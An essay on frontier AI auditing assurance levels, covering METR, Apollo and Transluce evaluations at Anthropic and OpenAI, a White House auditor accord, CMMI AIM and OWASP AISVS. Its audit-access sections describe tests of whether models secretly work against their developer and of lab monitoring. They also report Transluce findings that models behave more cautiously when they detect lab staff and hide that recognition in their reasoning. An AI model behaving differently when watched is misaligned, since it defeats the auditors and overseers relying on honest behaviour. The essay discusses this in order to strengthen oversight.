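*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version and could confirm publicly that the redactions were reasonable. (Three of the paper's authors work at METR.) The October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment also looks like AAL-1, since it was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report. A three-week visit to OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research looks like AAL-1 too, at least in length. They examined how the company monitors its AI agents, and OpenAI redacted large parts of their report, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026).

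Even limited access to private documents can change what the public learns. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, but in the private version, which METR read, the company considered it plausible that AI already had.

Newer arrangements go further. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

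OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
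- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

By the paper's criteria, Apollo's project is close to AAL-2 in length and access, since it includes training data, unreleased models and conversations with researchers. Its scope is narrower, because AAL-2 also covers how a company makes and follows its safety decisions. METR's alignment assessment has the depth of AAL-2 but only the breadth of AAL-1, because it covers a single training run. Employee-like access at Anthropic could support AAL-2 or even parts of AAL-3, and the paper suggests embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs. But AAL-3 also requires that auditors can examine anything they choose and that more than one accredited auditor takes part.

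Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, but readers will still not know what the staff said.

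Closer access can make auditors less independent. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mostly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Both points seem right, which is a problem for the AALs because they treat deeper access as a source of confidence. Employing several auditors, or rotating them, would reduce this risk.

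Models may also behave differently for auditors. Krywko describes Transluce research in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person. An AAL-1 audit that relies on standard tests could easily miss this. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to study the model's inner workings to find hard-to-detect behaviour, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

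Still, Anthropic and OpenAI began to move beyond AAL-1 within a year of the proposal. Amodei made a public promise, OpenAI matched it, and both companies signed a White House accord on AI in September. Procurement rules, insurers and an oversight body seem to have had little to do with the move. This is what the climbing hypothesis predicts, although OpenAI's first agreements were weaker than its promise and most of the results are still to come.

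Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. As Stan lists it, the commitment is only to hire an auditor, which a company could apparently meet with a few weeks of AAL-1 work. The accord will therefore test whether less enthusiastic companies go further. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all stop there, most of the signatories will have settled at AAL-1.

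### CMMI's AI maturity model

The CMMI Institute launched an AI version of its maturity model, CMMI AIM, in June 2026. It is for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI, and grades how well the organization manages AI rather than how dangerous its systems are. According to CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), 126 of the model's 276 practices now include guidance on AI. Certified CMMI lead appraisers can take an extra course to assess organizations against it, so outsiders check the level, as they do for ordinary CMMI ratings.

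ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration* lists eight areas. An appraisal must cover data, security and either development or services, but the separate safety area is optional. Leaving it out may suit a company that uses AI to sort job applications into folders, but a customer who sees an AI maturity level could easily assume that it covers safety.

Demand will most likely come from the customers of IT service companies. IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), an American contractor, took part in the pilot. In ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*, an IBM partner links the model to "new avenues for growth", and Infosys presents it as something it can offer clients. IBM also sponsored the group that wrote the AI guidance, and Infosys contributed to the content and the assessment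 method, so their participation in the pilot doesn't show that organizations that didn't help design the model would want a rating.

GTSC's experience is more informative because it includes specific changes that followed an assessment, though this is one company's account, published by the owner of the scheme. The pilot showed that GTSC's teams were using AI widely without common rules, according to ISACA's *Case Study How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC’s AI Strategy*. GTSC then appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and turned the findings into tasks with named owners. It plans an AIM appraisal in 2027, along with one for CMMI's level 5. GTSC advises others to "go in looking for gaps, not a good score", which is easier in a pilot than in an appraisal whose result will appear in a bid for work.

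### OWASP's verification levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 security requirements that a developer or tester can check one by one. One requires AI agents' login credentials to change on a set schedule. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI applications, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and Level 3 for likely targets of sophisticated attacks, such as critical infrastructure.

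Organizations choose their own target level according to their risk, but OWASP advises that "most production systems should aim for at least Level 2". A company that runs a customer-facing chatbot at Level 1 therefore cannot easily present that level as good practice, though nothing prevents it from staying there without publicizing it. OWASP suggests using the standard in security tests and audits but names no body to certify the results, so a claimed level may be only a self-assessment, with the weaknesses that defence contractors' self-assessments had.

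OWASP recommends that buyers cite its requirements when choosing AI suppliers, so they could ask for a particular level. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard expects customers, regulators and boards to demand more evidence of this kind. His employer, LRQA, sells security testing. He names no buyer that has required a level, and neither he nor OWASP gives figures for how many organizations use the standard or which level they choose.
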